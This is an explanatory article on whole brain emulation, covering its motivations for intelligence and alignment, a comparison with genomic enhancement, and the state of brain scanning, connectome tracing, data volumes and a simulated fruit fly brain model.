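# Whole brain emulation as a route to greater intelligence or aligned AI: requirements, cost, regulation and timing compared with genomic enhancement

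## What whole brain emulation is and why it is proposed

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a brain in fine detail and build from the scan a computer model that works the way the brain does. Science fiction usually calls it "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), which came out of a workshop at Oxford University in May 2007, is the standard statement of the idea and sets out the technologies it would need and the assumptions it rests on. Nobody has yet produced a complete emulation of any animal's brain, not even that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Interest in emulating human brains comes partly from neuroscience and medicine, and partly from the hopes that an emulation could reach human-level or greater intelligence without machine learning and that an AI copied from a human brain would start out with human values.

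### Emulation and simulation

Simulations and emulations are both models that reproduce what another system does. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches the system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by going through the same internal causal steps, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

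Their example is a language model (a program that learns to predict text) trained on one person's diary. The program may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, since these are statistical patterns in the text. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. A true emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory from the trace it left in the brain, or report that there is none. The difference arises because a diary holds far less information than is needed to specify the state of the writer's brain, so a great many different brains are compatible with the same pages.

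Sandberg and Bostrom also define the distinction formally. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same series of inputs from nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This excludes a model whose internal rule is unrelated to f and whose outputs match only because of the choice of G.

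Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the strict version is too demanding for brains. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until two near-identical copies behave differently, and even a network of three neurons can be chaotic. They suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that met this standard would do something the original person might have done on a given day, though not exactly what the person would have done.

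Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the real brain. They list the minimum properties a model needs to count as an emulation, but treat accuracy as a separate question, so a model can have those properties and still predict badly.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. Most neurons in the human brain signal with spikes, brief pulses of voltage that travel along a thin fibre called the axon to synapses, the points where the cell meets other neurons. At a typical synapse, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter into a narrow gap. The chemical binds to receptors on the next cell and makes that cell more or less likely to spike. Synapses strengthen and weaken with activity, and over longer periods some disappear while new ones form. Learning and memory depend on these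 changes, which neuroscientists call plasticity. The brain also contains glial cells, which do not spike, as well as hormones and slow-acting signalling molecules. Researchers do not yet know how much of this an emulation must include.

An adult human brain weighs 1.3 to 1.4 kilograms and has a volume of roughly 1,200 cubic centimetres. Of its roughly 86 billion neurons, about 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. The number of synapses is much less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, so the average neuron has about 1,000 to 12,000. The firmest estimate, 164 trillion give or take 17 percent, covers only the neocortex. In recordings from patients, neurons in the cortex and hippocampus often average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second at baseline, and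 some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and a mouse about 70 million. Most research relevant to emulation uses these smaller animals. By neuron count alone, a human brain is about 1,200 times larger than a mouse brain.

### Copying the parts without understanding the whole

The central idea of *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) is that people could build a working brain without first knowing how brains produce thought. According to the roadmap, an emulator needs a database of all the relevant low-level facts about a brain, together with the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. It needs to include how a patch of cortex is wired and how it responds to signals, but not why it is wired that way or what it contributes to speech or planning. For example, if synchronised oscillations turn out to be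 important for binding features into a single concept, a correct model of the neurons will produce them whether or not the programmers knew that they mattered. Similarly, someone who writes an emulator for an old computer has to reproduce its processor and memory, but need not understand every program that people ran on it.

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, researchers still need theories to decide which data to collect, and they need to know something about what a brain does to check whether the model does the same.

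A more important assumption is what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level of size or speed, the behaviour of the larger system stops depending on the details of the smaller one. Computers have this property because their logic does not depend on the exact currents in the circuits, so an emulator can track bits and ignore electrons. Predicting a turbulent flow at large scale, by contrast, requires computing the small scale as well. In the brain, the separation might occur at the synapse, where a simplified rule for signal strength could replace the full chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if there is no such separation above roughly the level of atoms.

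There is little evidence on how detailed an emulation must be. Experimenters can sway an animal's sensory decision by stimulating a single neuron, which shows that small disturbances sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. This is a reason to model individual neurons, but it does not show that an emulation must also model individual molecules. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the question unresolved and think only experiments on small animals can settle it.

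So instead of a theory of intelligence, the roadmap needs a sufficiently complete biology of the components, which may also be hard to obtain. Benson-Tilsen argues in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) that researchers have some grasp of what happens inside a neuron within a second but know little about processes that take longer than about five seconds, and that these slow processes are necessary for the kind of thinking anyone would want to emulate. If he is right, a team could copy the wiring perfectly and still lack the local rules that emulation requires.

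Whole brain emulation requires the ability to record brain activity, map brain structure and simulate the brain on a computer. Researchers record activity in a living brain with implanted electrodes or with microscopes that detect fluorescent proteins in active neurons. To map structure, technicians chemically fix the tissue of a dead brain, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image the sections, and trace each neuron through the stack of images. This produces a connectome, the complete map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. For the simulation, modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, adjust the parameters until the model reproduces the recorded activity, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body so that it can receive sensory input and control movement.

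The 2008 roadmap divided the work differently, into scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating, under which the model's parameters would come from the scan. Recording neural activity now comes first because a wiring diagram alone does not show how each cell responds to its inputs. But no foreseeable method will record every neuron in a living human brain, so researchers building a human emulation will still have to infer much of the cells' behaviour from structure and molecules, using relationships they first work out in worms, fish and flies.

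### Two hopes about artificial intelligence

Many of the reasons for attempting emulation are unrelated to AI. Neuroscientists could use a faithful model to run experiments that they can't run on a living brain, and clinicians could use it to test psychiatric and neurological treatments. Sandberg and Bostrom also cite the economic effects of minds that can be copied and the possibility of backing up particular people.

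Whole brain emulation might lead to greater intelligence because it would copy the human brain, which already has the abilities researchers want. Most current efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can, instead rely on machine learning, in which a program acquires its abilities by training on data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes emulation as a pathway to AGI that is independent of advances in machine learning and has its own bottlenecks, so one could stall without the other stalling. The report discusses emulation only in a short appendix passage that relies on the 2008 roadmap, and language models did the report's primary drafting under human direction and checking. The report shows that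 forecasters still consider emulation, but it adds little evidence that emulation would work.

Emulation is also only partly independent of machine learning, which would not be the source of an emulation's intelligence but already supplies some of the tools for building one. Schons (2026) writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that he once found brain emulation absurd but changed his mind after several technical advances. One was PATHFINDER, a neural network from Google Research that greatly reduces the human labour of checking traced neurons.

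A faithful emulation of an ordinary person, running at ordinary speed, would be only as intelligent as that person. Benson-Tilsen lists the advantages of running a mind as software: faster processing, more hardware than fits in a skull, access to every internal state, exact repetition of a computation, and the ability to duplicate a running mind and test changes on the copies. Researchers could speed up or copy an emulation without understanding how thought works, but to improve the quality of its thinking they would need the understanding that the roadmap set aside, because they would have to find out which changes help.

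The other hope concerns alignment, the problem of building an AI whose goals and conduct fit what people want of it. Proponents hope that an AI with the architecture of a human brain may also have human values, without anyone having to write them down or train them in. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this motivates some people, but say only that such an architecture could ease the problem. Schons, who led the project behind their report, says that limiting the risks of advanced AI was his main reason for taking up the subject, but that he has become less certain of it given the speed of AI development. Benson-Tilsen is more hostile to the idea. He fears that an imperfect copy would have distorted values and that even a partial success could hasten dangerous AGI.

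Greater intelligence and aligned AI place slightly different requirements on an emulation. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, assembled from data on many brains, without any one person's memories or personality. Such a model might work well as a source of general intelligence. Someone who wants an AI with trustworthy values would also need to know whose values, if anyone's, a composite brain has.

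### The comparison with genomic enhancement

Genomic intelligence enhancement means raising the cognitive ability of future people, or possibly of adults, by selecting or editing genetic variants that correlate with intelligence. The brain still grows through ordinary biological development, and the only change is to the genome it develops from or, in adults, to the genes in existing brain cells.

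Whole brain emulation and genomic enhancement both attract people who doubt that today's researchers will solve alignment in time and who want more capable minds to work on it. On the online forum LessWrong, a prospective donor with this worry asked Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who advocates the genomic route, which of the two was more likely to succeed. The donor suggested that emulation seemed to need much more money, but that its progress might be easier to measure and it might meet less regulation. Benson-Tilsen replied by pointing to his overview, in which he firmly opposes emulation. He argues that emulation is harder, more speculative and riskier because it has to create a working mind from nothing, whereas the other methods modify a normal human brain that already works. He also warns that the numbers in the overview's summary table are made up.

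The donor's three suggestions are separate claims that need separate tests. Schons guesses that a first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, give or take a factor of ten. Benson-Tilsen estimates that one promising method of genomic selection would cost very roughly $100,000 once a necessary technique has been developed. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers an entire research programme and the second covers only the use of a finished technology.

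Sandberg and Bostrom also made the claim about measurement in 2008, arguing that emulation has a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no clear metric of how far off success was. Sarma and colleagues cite scanning resolution and simulation speed as clearer milestones than AI benchmarks. Benson-Tilsen takes nearly the opposite view. He writes that an experiment to show whether the whole pipeline works would be extremely expensive, and that tests of the separate parts are hard to calibrate because it is unclear what to compare them with. Both sides can be right about their own examples, since a laboratory can easily measure a doubling of scanning resolution without learning how much closer it is to a working emulation.

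Benson-Tilsen calls germline engineering, the making of a child from a cell with a chosen genome, the most politically contentious of the methods he surveys. Emulation involves no embryos, but it does involve human brain tissue, animal experiments and, where researchers record from people, electrodes in patients' brains. Schons lists the ethics of using human tissue among the things that will slow emulation down. Whether emulation would face lighter regulation than germline engineering depends on what each country's laws forbid, permit or do not cover.

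## Preserving, imaging and tracing a human brain

A map of a brain's wiring has to show every synapse and every fibre that leads to one. Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres wide and the thinnest axons only about 50, so researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. At 20 nanometres, a human brain contains about 1.5 × 10^20 voxels. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the task to mapping the Earth from space. If a map of the planet's whole surface had that many pixels, each would cover a square about two millimetres on a side.

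Laboratories have completed every step for fruit flies, from fixing the tissue to correcting the traced neurons. They have completed most of the steps for about a cubic millimetre each of mouse and human cortex. A whole human brain has more than a million times the volume of either sample.

### Fixing and cutting the tissue

Fixation stops decay by bonding the tissue's molecules in place. The usual fixatives are aldehydes such as formaldehyde, which link proteins to one another. Fixation has to be fast because cells begin to swell and break down within minutes of losing their oxygen supply. With laboratory animals, technicians pump the fixative through the blood vessels as they kill the animal, so that the fixative quickly reaches every part of the brain. If tissue is instead immersed in fixative, the chemical has to diffuse inwards, and the time needed grows with the square of the distance.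 A block one centimetre thick takes about 100 times as long as one a millimetre thick.

The best-studied piece of human cortex did not have this problem because it was small and was removed from a living patient during epilepsy surgery. A whole human brain would have to be perfused through its blood vessels at death or very soon after, and national laws differ on what is allowed at that point.

Technicians then cut the fixed brain into pieces that the chemicals can penetrate and the equipment can hold. Slices about a millimetre thick have routinely given good results, but they are harder to cut cleanly from larger brains. Each cut also risks losing a thin layer of tissue, which matters because thousands of axons may cross it. Electron microscopy requires much thinner sections. The team that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex cut it into 25,000 sections. A human brain would make about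 1.2 million blocks of that size, or about 30 billion sections.

Software can hide some of the damage. The researchers who mapped a male fruit fly's nervous system in 2026 imaged it in separate blocks, which didn't quite meet when reassembled. They filled the gaps using a generative model, a program that produces plausible images, to make the tissue look continuous, as Michał Januszewski of Google explains in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* (2026). This makes tracing easier, but the generated tissue is only a guess at what was in the gaps.

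### Why the scan destroys the brain

All methods that can resolve synapses across large volumes need dead tissue, and most of them destroy it. Some electron microscopes shave off the surface they have just imaged, and expansion microscopy breaks down the tissue's structure so that it can swell. A living person would have to be scanned from outside or through the skull, and each known way of doing this fails for a different physical reason.

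Visible light scatters in brain tissue, which limits imaging of individual cells to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Even in perfectly clear tissue, diffraction would stop an ordinary light microscope from separating points closer than about 250 nanometres sideways or 550 nanometres in depth. Magnetic resonance imaging reaches the whole brain, but the signal from each voxel shrinks with the voxel's volume, and a 1-millimetre voxel has 10^15 times the volume of a 10-nanometre one. X-rays penetrate well and might in theory resolve about 10 nanometres in frozen samples, but the dose needed at that resolution damages even dead tissue. Electrons barely penetrate tissue.

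The brain also moves with each heartbeat and breath, and surgeons who record from single neurons during open-skull operations already need software to correct for this. Some synapses change within minutes, so a scan that took days would combine parts of the brain recorded at different times. A future technique might still scan living brains, but it would have to overcome all these limits at once, and nobody has proposed one that does.

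So if researchers later discover that they should have stained for another protein, they usually can't go back to the same tissue. One exception is array tomography, a form of electron microscopy in which technicians keep the sections on tape or silicon wafers and can stain and image them again.

### Electron microscopy

Electron microscopy is the most mature method and produced all the complete connectomes so far. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which bind to cell membranes and scatter electrons, so cell outlines stand out in the images. Transmission electron microscopes pass a beam through sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, while scanning electron microscopes sweep it across a surface. Some scanning instruments shave each imaged layer off the tissue block with a diamond knife. Others use an ion beam, which can remove layers as thin as 5 nanometres but covers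 large areas more slowly.

The fastest instruments split the electron beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side, and can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that sample changes and downtime reduce the average over continuous operation to between 100 and 200 million.

Electron microscopes show shape in great detail but very little chemistry. A synapse appears as a dark patch between two membranes, and the image doesn't show which receptor proteins it contains. Researchers also struggle to find gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between some neurons, which are only about 2 nanometres wide. These omissions matter for emulation because receptors and ion channels help determine how a cell responds to its inputs.

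### Expansion microscopy and barcodes

In expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, researchers enlarge the tissue instead of improving the microscope. They soak a fixed slice in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, anchor its molecules to the gel, and break down the structures that hold the tissue together. When they add water, the gel swells and the molecules move apart while keeping their relative positions. They can repeat the process with further gels. Routine protocols enlarge tissue 4 to 16 times in each direction, and recent ones reach 40 times. At 16 times, a human brain would grow about 4,100-fold in volume, to nearly five cubic metres of gel.

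The most complete demonstration for mapping neurons is LICONN (2025). Researchers stained all the protein in expanded mouse cortex and hippocampus and imaged it with a standard confocal microscope, resolving details of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 nanometres in depth. After automatic tracing and manual correction, their reconstructions were about as accurate as the best from electron microscopy. They also labelled particular proteins in the same tissue to distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, and labelled the protein connexin-43 to reveal gap junctions.

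Expansion protocols can now show about 20 proteins in one sample, but only through repeated rounds of staining and imaging. The LICONN team partly avoided this by training a neural network to predict where some synaptic proteins are from the structural image alone. That would save time on a large brain if the predictions are also accurate in regions the network was not trained on.

Expansion also makes it easier to use barcodes, which are combinations of proteins that identify individual neurons. Researchers use viruses to deliver genes for a set of marker proteins, and each neuron produces a random selection of them. Antibody staining then gives each cell its own colour code. If a section is lost or a thin axon becomes hard to follow, software can match the code on either side of the break. The research nonprofit E11 Bio is developing such barcodes for whole mammalian brains.

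The codes do not have to be unique for this to work. With 25 markers, each present or absent, there are 2^25 possible codes, or about 34 million, so about 2,400 of the brain's 80 billion neurons would share each code. Confusion matters most when two neurons with the same code are also connected. If a neuron has about 4,000 distinct partners, the chance that at least one of them shares its code is roughly 1 in 8,400 (4,000 divided by 34 million). Across 80 billion neurons, that is about 10 million, which agrees with the estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues of how many neurons in a human brain would share both a barcode and a synapse. Software could use the neurons' positions to tell many of them apart.

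Getting the barcode genes into neurons is a harder problem than the number of codes. Viruses injected into the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells. Neurons must also make the barcode proteins while alive, so a human donor would need gene delivery throughout the brain before death. Antibody stains don't require this, because technicians apply them to tissue that is already fixed. Barcodes are therefore much less practical for a human brain than expansion microscopy itself, even if they succeed in mice.

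### X-ray imaging

X-rays can pass through several cubic millimetres of tissue, so the tissue does not have to be cut into thin sections. Avoiding sectioning would remove many of the gaps and distortions that make neurons hard to trace. The X-rays usually come from a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped accelerator that produces very bright beams. Researchers have imaged individual synapses this way, but only in small samples. Scientists from many fields compete for time at each synchrotron, so access is scarce.

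The SYNAPSE collaboration, which involves about ten synchrotron facilities, plans to image an entire human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres. It has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, and at that speed a whole brain would take a little over two years. A resolution of 300 nanometres is enough to locate cells and follow large bundles of fibres, but not to see synapses. A 300-nanometre cube contains 27,000 cubes of 10 nanometres, so even at the same number of voxels a second, a scan at 10 nanometres would take about 60,000 years. One theoretical proposal is to expand the tissue before X-raying it, which would allow a coarser resolution but increase the volume to be scanned.

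### How many microscopes for how many years

These methods can be compared in scope-years, where one scope-year is the output of one microscope running for a year. LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running without a break for a year (8,760 hours) would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging it would take about 900,000 scope-years.

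LICONN's speed depends more on the microscope than on how the tissue is prepared. ExA-SPIM, a microscope built for expanded tissue, illuminates a thin sheet of the sample and photographs the whole sheet at once. It collects voxels about 56 times faster than the LICONN microscope, but its resolution is too coarse to trace every neuron. A microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's resolution would reduce the requirement to about 16,000 scope-years, but nobody has built one yet.

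The usual estimate for imaging a human brain by electron microscopy is about 190,000 microscope-years. It scales up a calculation by Zanichelli and colleagues that twenty 91-beam microscopes would need about four years, or 80 microscope-years, to image the 500 cubic millimetres of a mouse brain. A human brain has 2,400 times that volume. Nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution, although people sometimes quote the mouse figure as though someone had.

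The arithmetic is correct. At 10 nanometres, 500 cubic millimetres contain 5 × 10^17 voxels, which a microscope imaging 200 million voxels a second would take about 79 years to image. However, 200 million is the top of Zanichelli and colleagues' range for sustained speed. At 100 million, the human figure doubles to about 380,000 scope-years. A separate estimate for the mouse, which Schons cites from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, is twenty electron microscopes running for about five years. Scaling this up the same way gives 240,000 scope-years for a human brain.

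| Method | Resolution in the original tissue | Speed of one instrument | Time for a human brain | Molecular information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | 10 nm voxels | 100–200 million voxels a second | 190,000–380,000 scope-years | Very little |
| LICONN with a standard confocal microscope | about 20 nm sideways, 50 nm in depth | 17 million voxels a second | about 900,000 scope-years | Selected proteins, including gap junctions |
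| LICONN with optics 56 times faster (not yet built) | the same, if the optics allow it | about 950 million voxels a second | about 16,000 scope-years | The same |

The comparison makes expansion microscopy look better than it should in two ways. The electron microscopy figures include downtime, while the LICONN figures assume that the microscope runs continuously. LICONN's voxels also have about 2.4 times the volume of a 10-nanometre cube, so it covers more tissue with the same number of voxels. Further rounds of staining would add to LICONN's total of 16,000 scope-years, and four full rounds of imaging would raise it to 64,000.

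Even so, expansion microscopy looks like the better prospect for a human brain, because it uses simpler instruments and records molecular information that electron microscopy misses. If imaging the brain takes 16,000 microscope-years, a thousand expansion microscopes would finish in 16 years. A thousand electron microscopes would take at least 190 years, and only a handful of facilities have several of the fast models.

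### Aligning and tracing

Software first has to align the images, because each section may have stretched, folded or shifted. Poor alignment is a leading cause of later errors, since an axon that appears to jump sideways between two images is easy to confuse with its neighbour. The best recent programs leave genuine misalignments in as few as 0.06 percent of image pairs.

The next step is segmentation, in which neural networks assign each voxel to a cell. One widely used type, the flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a neuron and spreads outwards until it reaches the membrane. These networks make split errors, which break one neuron into several pieces, and merge errors, which join parts of different neurons. A merge is often worse for an emulation because it can create thousands of false connections.

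Even a small error rate is a serious problem when tracing long axons. Suppose software makes an error with probability p at each step from one image to the next, independently of the other steps. It then follows an axon correctly through n images with probability (1 − p)^n. An axon one millimetre long, imaged every 20 nanometres, passes through 50,000 images. To trace it correctly 90 percent of the time, the software must fail at only about 2 steps in a million. To trace an axon that crosses 10 centimetres of a human brain equally reliably, the error rate would have to be 100 times lower.

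Proofreading, in which people correct these errors, is the slowest part of the work. Schons estimates that it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron. In the human sample, expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, proofreading the 86 billion neurons of a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full time for a year. The total would probably be higher, because the human sample was a slab only 170 micrometres thick and most of its neurons were cut off at the edges.

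### Automated proofreading

PATHFINDER, the neuron-tracing system that helped change Schons's mind about emulation, automates part of this checking. It first proposes many ways to join the fragments that segmentation produced. A second neural network, trained on thousands of human-verified reconstructions, then examines a larger region around each join. It scores how closely the result matches the branching, curvature and proportions of a real neuron, and the system rejects joins that look implausible.

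PATHFINDER's developers reported in a 2025 preprint that it increased proofreading speed 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If this means an hour of a proofreader's time, as the comparison with manual work suggests, a cubic millimetre would still take about 15,000 hours, a mouse brain about 7 million and a human brain about 18 billion. Dividing the earlier estimate of 300 billion hours by 84 gives only about 4 billion for a human brain. For 1,000 people to proofread a human brain in ten years, the remaining labour would have to fall by a further factor of roughly 200 to 900.

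The speed figure also doesn't measure how many errors remain after proofreading. Schons describes PATHFINDER's accuracy as very high, but a human project would need to know how many errors remain per neuron or per volume of tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the field has no standard way of reporting this, so programs are hard to compare. They also note that the 84-fold gain comes from one high-quality type of electron microscope image and still needs confirmation on others.

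More progress is likely because each neuron that people correct becomes training data for the next program, and barcodes could settle cases that shape alone leaves ambiguous. Schons reports that many experts expect software to take over nearly all proofreading within years. This is plausible for flies and perhaps for mice. A human brain has longer axons and far more neurons, so tracing it requires much lower error rates than anyone has yet demonstrated.

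### The volume of data

At a resolution of 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, the images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and the world's total digital storage in 2025 is about 16 zettabytes by one estimate. The human sample already scanned produced 1.4 petabytes from about a cubic millimetre, which scales up to a similar figure of roughly 1.7 zettabytes for a whole brain.

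To complete such a scan in a year, the microscopes would have to output about 600 terabits a second. A recent method compresses electron microscope images 128-fold without harming later tracing, which would reduce the flow to about 5 terabits a second and the stored images to around 20 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte). A heavily labelled expansion scan might produce images in 30 colours, which would need about 140 terabits a second after the same compression. These rates are high but not unprecedented, since detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, generate about 8,000 terabits a second before filtering.

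The 128-fold compression method preserves what software needs to trace neurons, but it could lose details that tracing doesn't use and an emulation may need, such as the number of neurotransmitter packets waiting at a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that the first whole-brain projects will have to keep much more of the raw data. A voxel size of 25 nanometres would reduce the uncompressed total to between 128 and 180 exabytes, but at a lower resolution.

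### What researchers have mapped so far

The first connectome, published in 1986, was of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The researchers bought a computer in the early 1970s to trace the worm's 300 or so neurons, but it was not nearly powerful enough, so they marked up photographic prints with coloured pens. They also had to combine images from several worms. Researchers have since reconstructed nine more *C. elegans* connectomes.

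The fruit fly came next, with a map of a female's brain, completed in 2024, that covers about 140,000 neurons. In June 2026, laboratories at Harvard Medical School, Boston Children's Hospital and Princeton University published a connectome of about 160,000 neurons that also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, according to Finch's *Scientists mapped a fruit fly's 160,000 neurons*. Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) reports the team's finding that local circuits in the relevant parts of the body control many of the fly's behaviours. If similar circuits help control human movement, scanning only the brain would miss part of the control system.

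*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps the 166,691 neurons, all fully proofread, in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. Even with AI tools, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron, close to Schons's estimate for flies. Much of this work probably took place before PATHFINDER was available, so it doesn't fairly test the newest software.

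No vertebrate brain has a finished connectome. Several teams have imaged whole larval zebrafish brains and traced them automatically. In one project, researchers recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a living larva, then scanned the same brain. Schons expected its connectome in 2026, but in September researchers were still building it, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Brazilian news article on the fly brain map.

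The largest well-known map of mammalian tissue is MICrONS, which covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. More than 150 scientists worked on it for seven years, and it contains 523 million synapses, according to *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante. The article also reports 200,000 neurons, while Zanichelli and colleagues put the number at about 100,000. The higher figure may include other kinds of cell. Proofreaders have fully corrected only about 1,700 of the neurons, or 2 percent.

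The human sample, known as H01, is about 1.05 cubic millimetres of temporal lobe, less than a millionth of a whole brain. It is the largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to map every neuron. Software identified about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in it. When the researchers released the data, they had fully proofread 104 cells.

The next large step is to map a whole mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. According to the Wellcome Trust's report, the complete map could take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks about five years is possible with expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER, though nobody has yet used any of them to map a whole mammalian brain.

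## Turning a wiring diagram into working neurons

To simulate a connectome, researchers have to add a functional model, which is the set of equations and parameters that describe how each neuron and synapse responds to its inputs and changes with use. They can get part of this model from the scan and fit another part to recordings from living animals. The rest, mostly the slow changes behind learning, is still unknown.

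### What the map leaves out

Most basically, a wiring diagram omits the strength of each synapse. Images show how many synapses join two neurons, but not how much a spike arriving at one synapse changes the receiving cell's voltage. That depends on how much neurotransmitter the synapse releases and which receptors the receiving cell has. Modellers often use the number of synapses as a rough substitute for strength.

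Electron microscopy also misses many gap junctions. The 1986 map of the worm *C. elegans* includes about 600 gap junctions and about 5,000 chemical synapses, so a model without gap junctions would lack about a tenth of the known connections between neurons.

A larger gap is that wiring diagrams don't show neuromodulators. These are chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, and small proteins called neuropeptides, that can spread beyond a single synapse and change the way many neurons respond. *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, recalls the neuroscientist Eve Marder's classic demonstration, in a small cluster of lobster neurons, that neuromodulators can make the same wiring produce quite different activity. The worm has only about 300 neurons, but its genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptide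 and receptor. Some of these signals act within seconds and others over hours.

The images show glial cells but not their activity. Because a scan captures a single moment, it also doesn't show the rules by which synapses form, strengthen, weaken and disappear.

### A model of the whole fly brain

A model of the fruit fly's brain shows how much a connectome can do without most of this information. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the female fly connectome. (Shiu is also a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.) They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, one of the simplest kinds of model that still produces spikes. Each is a point neuron, which means that the model treats the cell as a single electrical unit and ignores its shape. Neuron i has a voltage v_i and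 an input g_i, which follow two equations:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

In the first equation, the voltage v_i moves towards V_rest + g_i at a speed set by the constant T, 20 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting value, V_rest, of −52 millivolts. In the second equation, the input g_i fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When another neuron j fires, g_i jumps by w_ji after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. If v_i reaches −45 millivolts, neuron i fires, its voltage returns to −52 millivolts, and it cannot respond again for 2.2 milliseconds.

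The weight w_ji is the number of synapses from j to i multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, with a plus sign if j excites other neurons and a minus sign if it inhibits them. A resting neuron fires when its voltage rises by 7 millivolts. Because the input fades before the voltage has fully responded, one spike at one excitatory synapse raises the voltage by about 0.04 millivolts at its peak. Roughly 160 excitatory synapses must therefore be active at the same instant to make a resting neuron fire. If each synapse is active 100 times a second, about 50 are enough.

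Only the wiring and the synapse counts come directly from the scanned brain. Software predicted each neuron's transmitter from the images. The researchers treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory, including the 7 percent that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. They took the threshold, delays and time constants from earlier work and gave every neuron the same values. They tuned only the 0.275 millivolts, choosing it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. The model has no gap junctions, neuropeptides, hunger or other internal states, and its synapses never change. All its neurons stay silent until the researchers stimulate some of them.

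MN9 helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, when the fly tastes food. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the researchers shuffled the connection weights at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The response therefore depends on the fly's particular wiring, not just on the general statistics of its connections.

Shiu and colleagues then tested the model against living flies. In the largest test, they bred flies in which light would switch on one type of neuron, a technique called optogenetics, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that activating 11 of the 106 cell types would cause movement, and 10 of those did. Four of the other 95 also caused movement, though the model had predicted they wouldn't.

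Of the 164 predictions that could be checked, 91 percent were correct. This figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because most cell types in the large test have no effect on the proboscis. Guessing "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 cell types in that test. Without that test, the model's accuracy was 84 percent.

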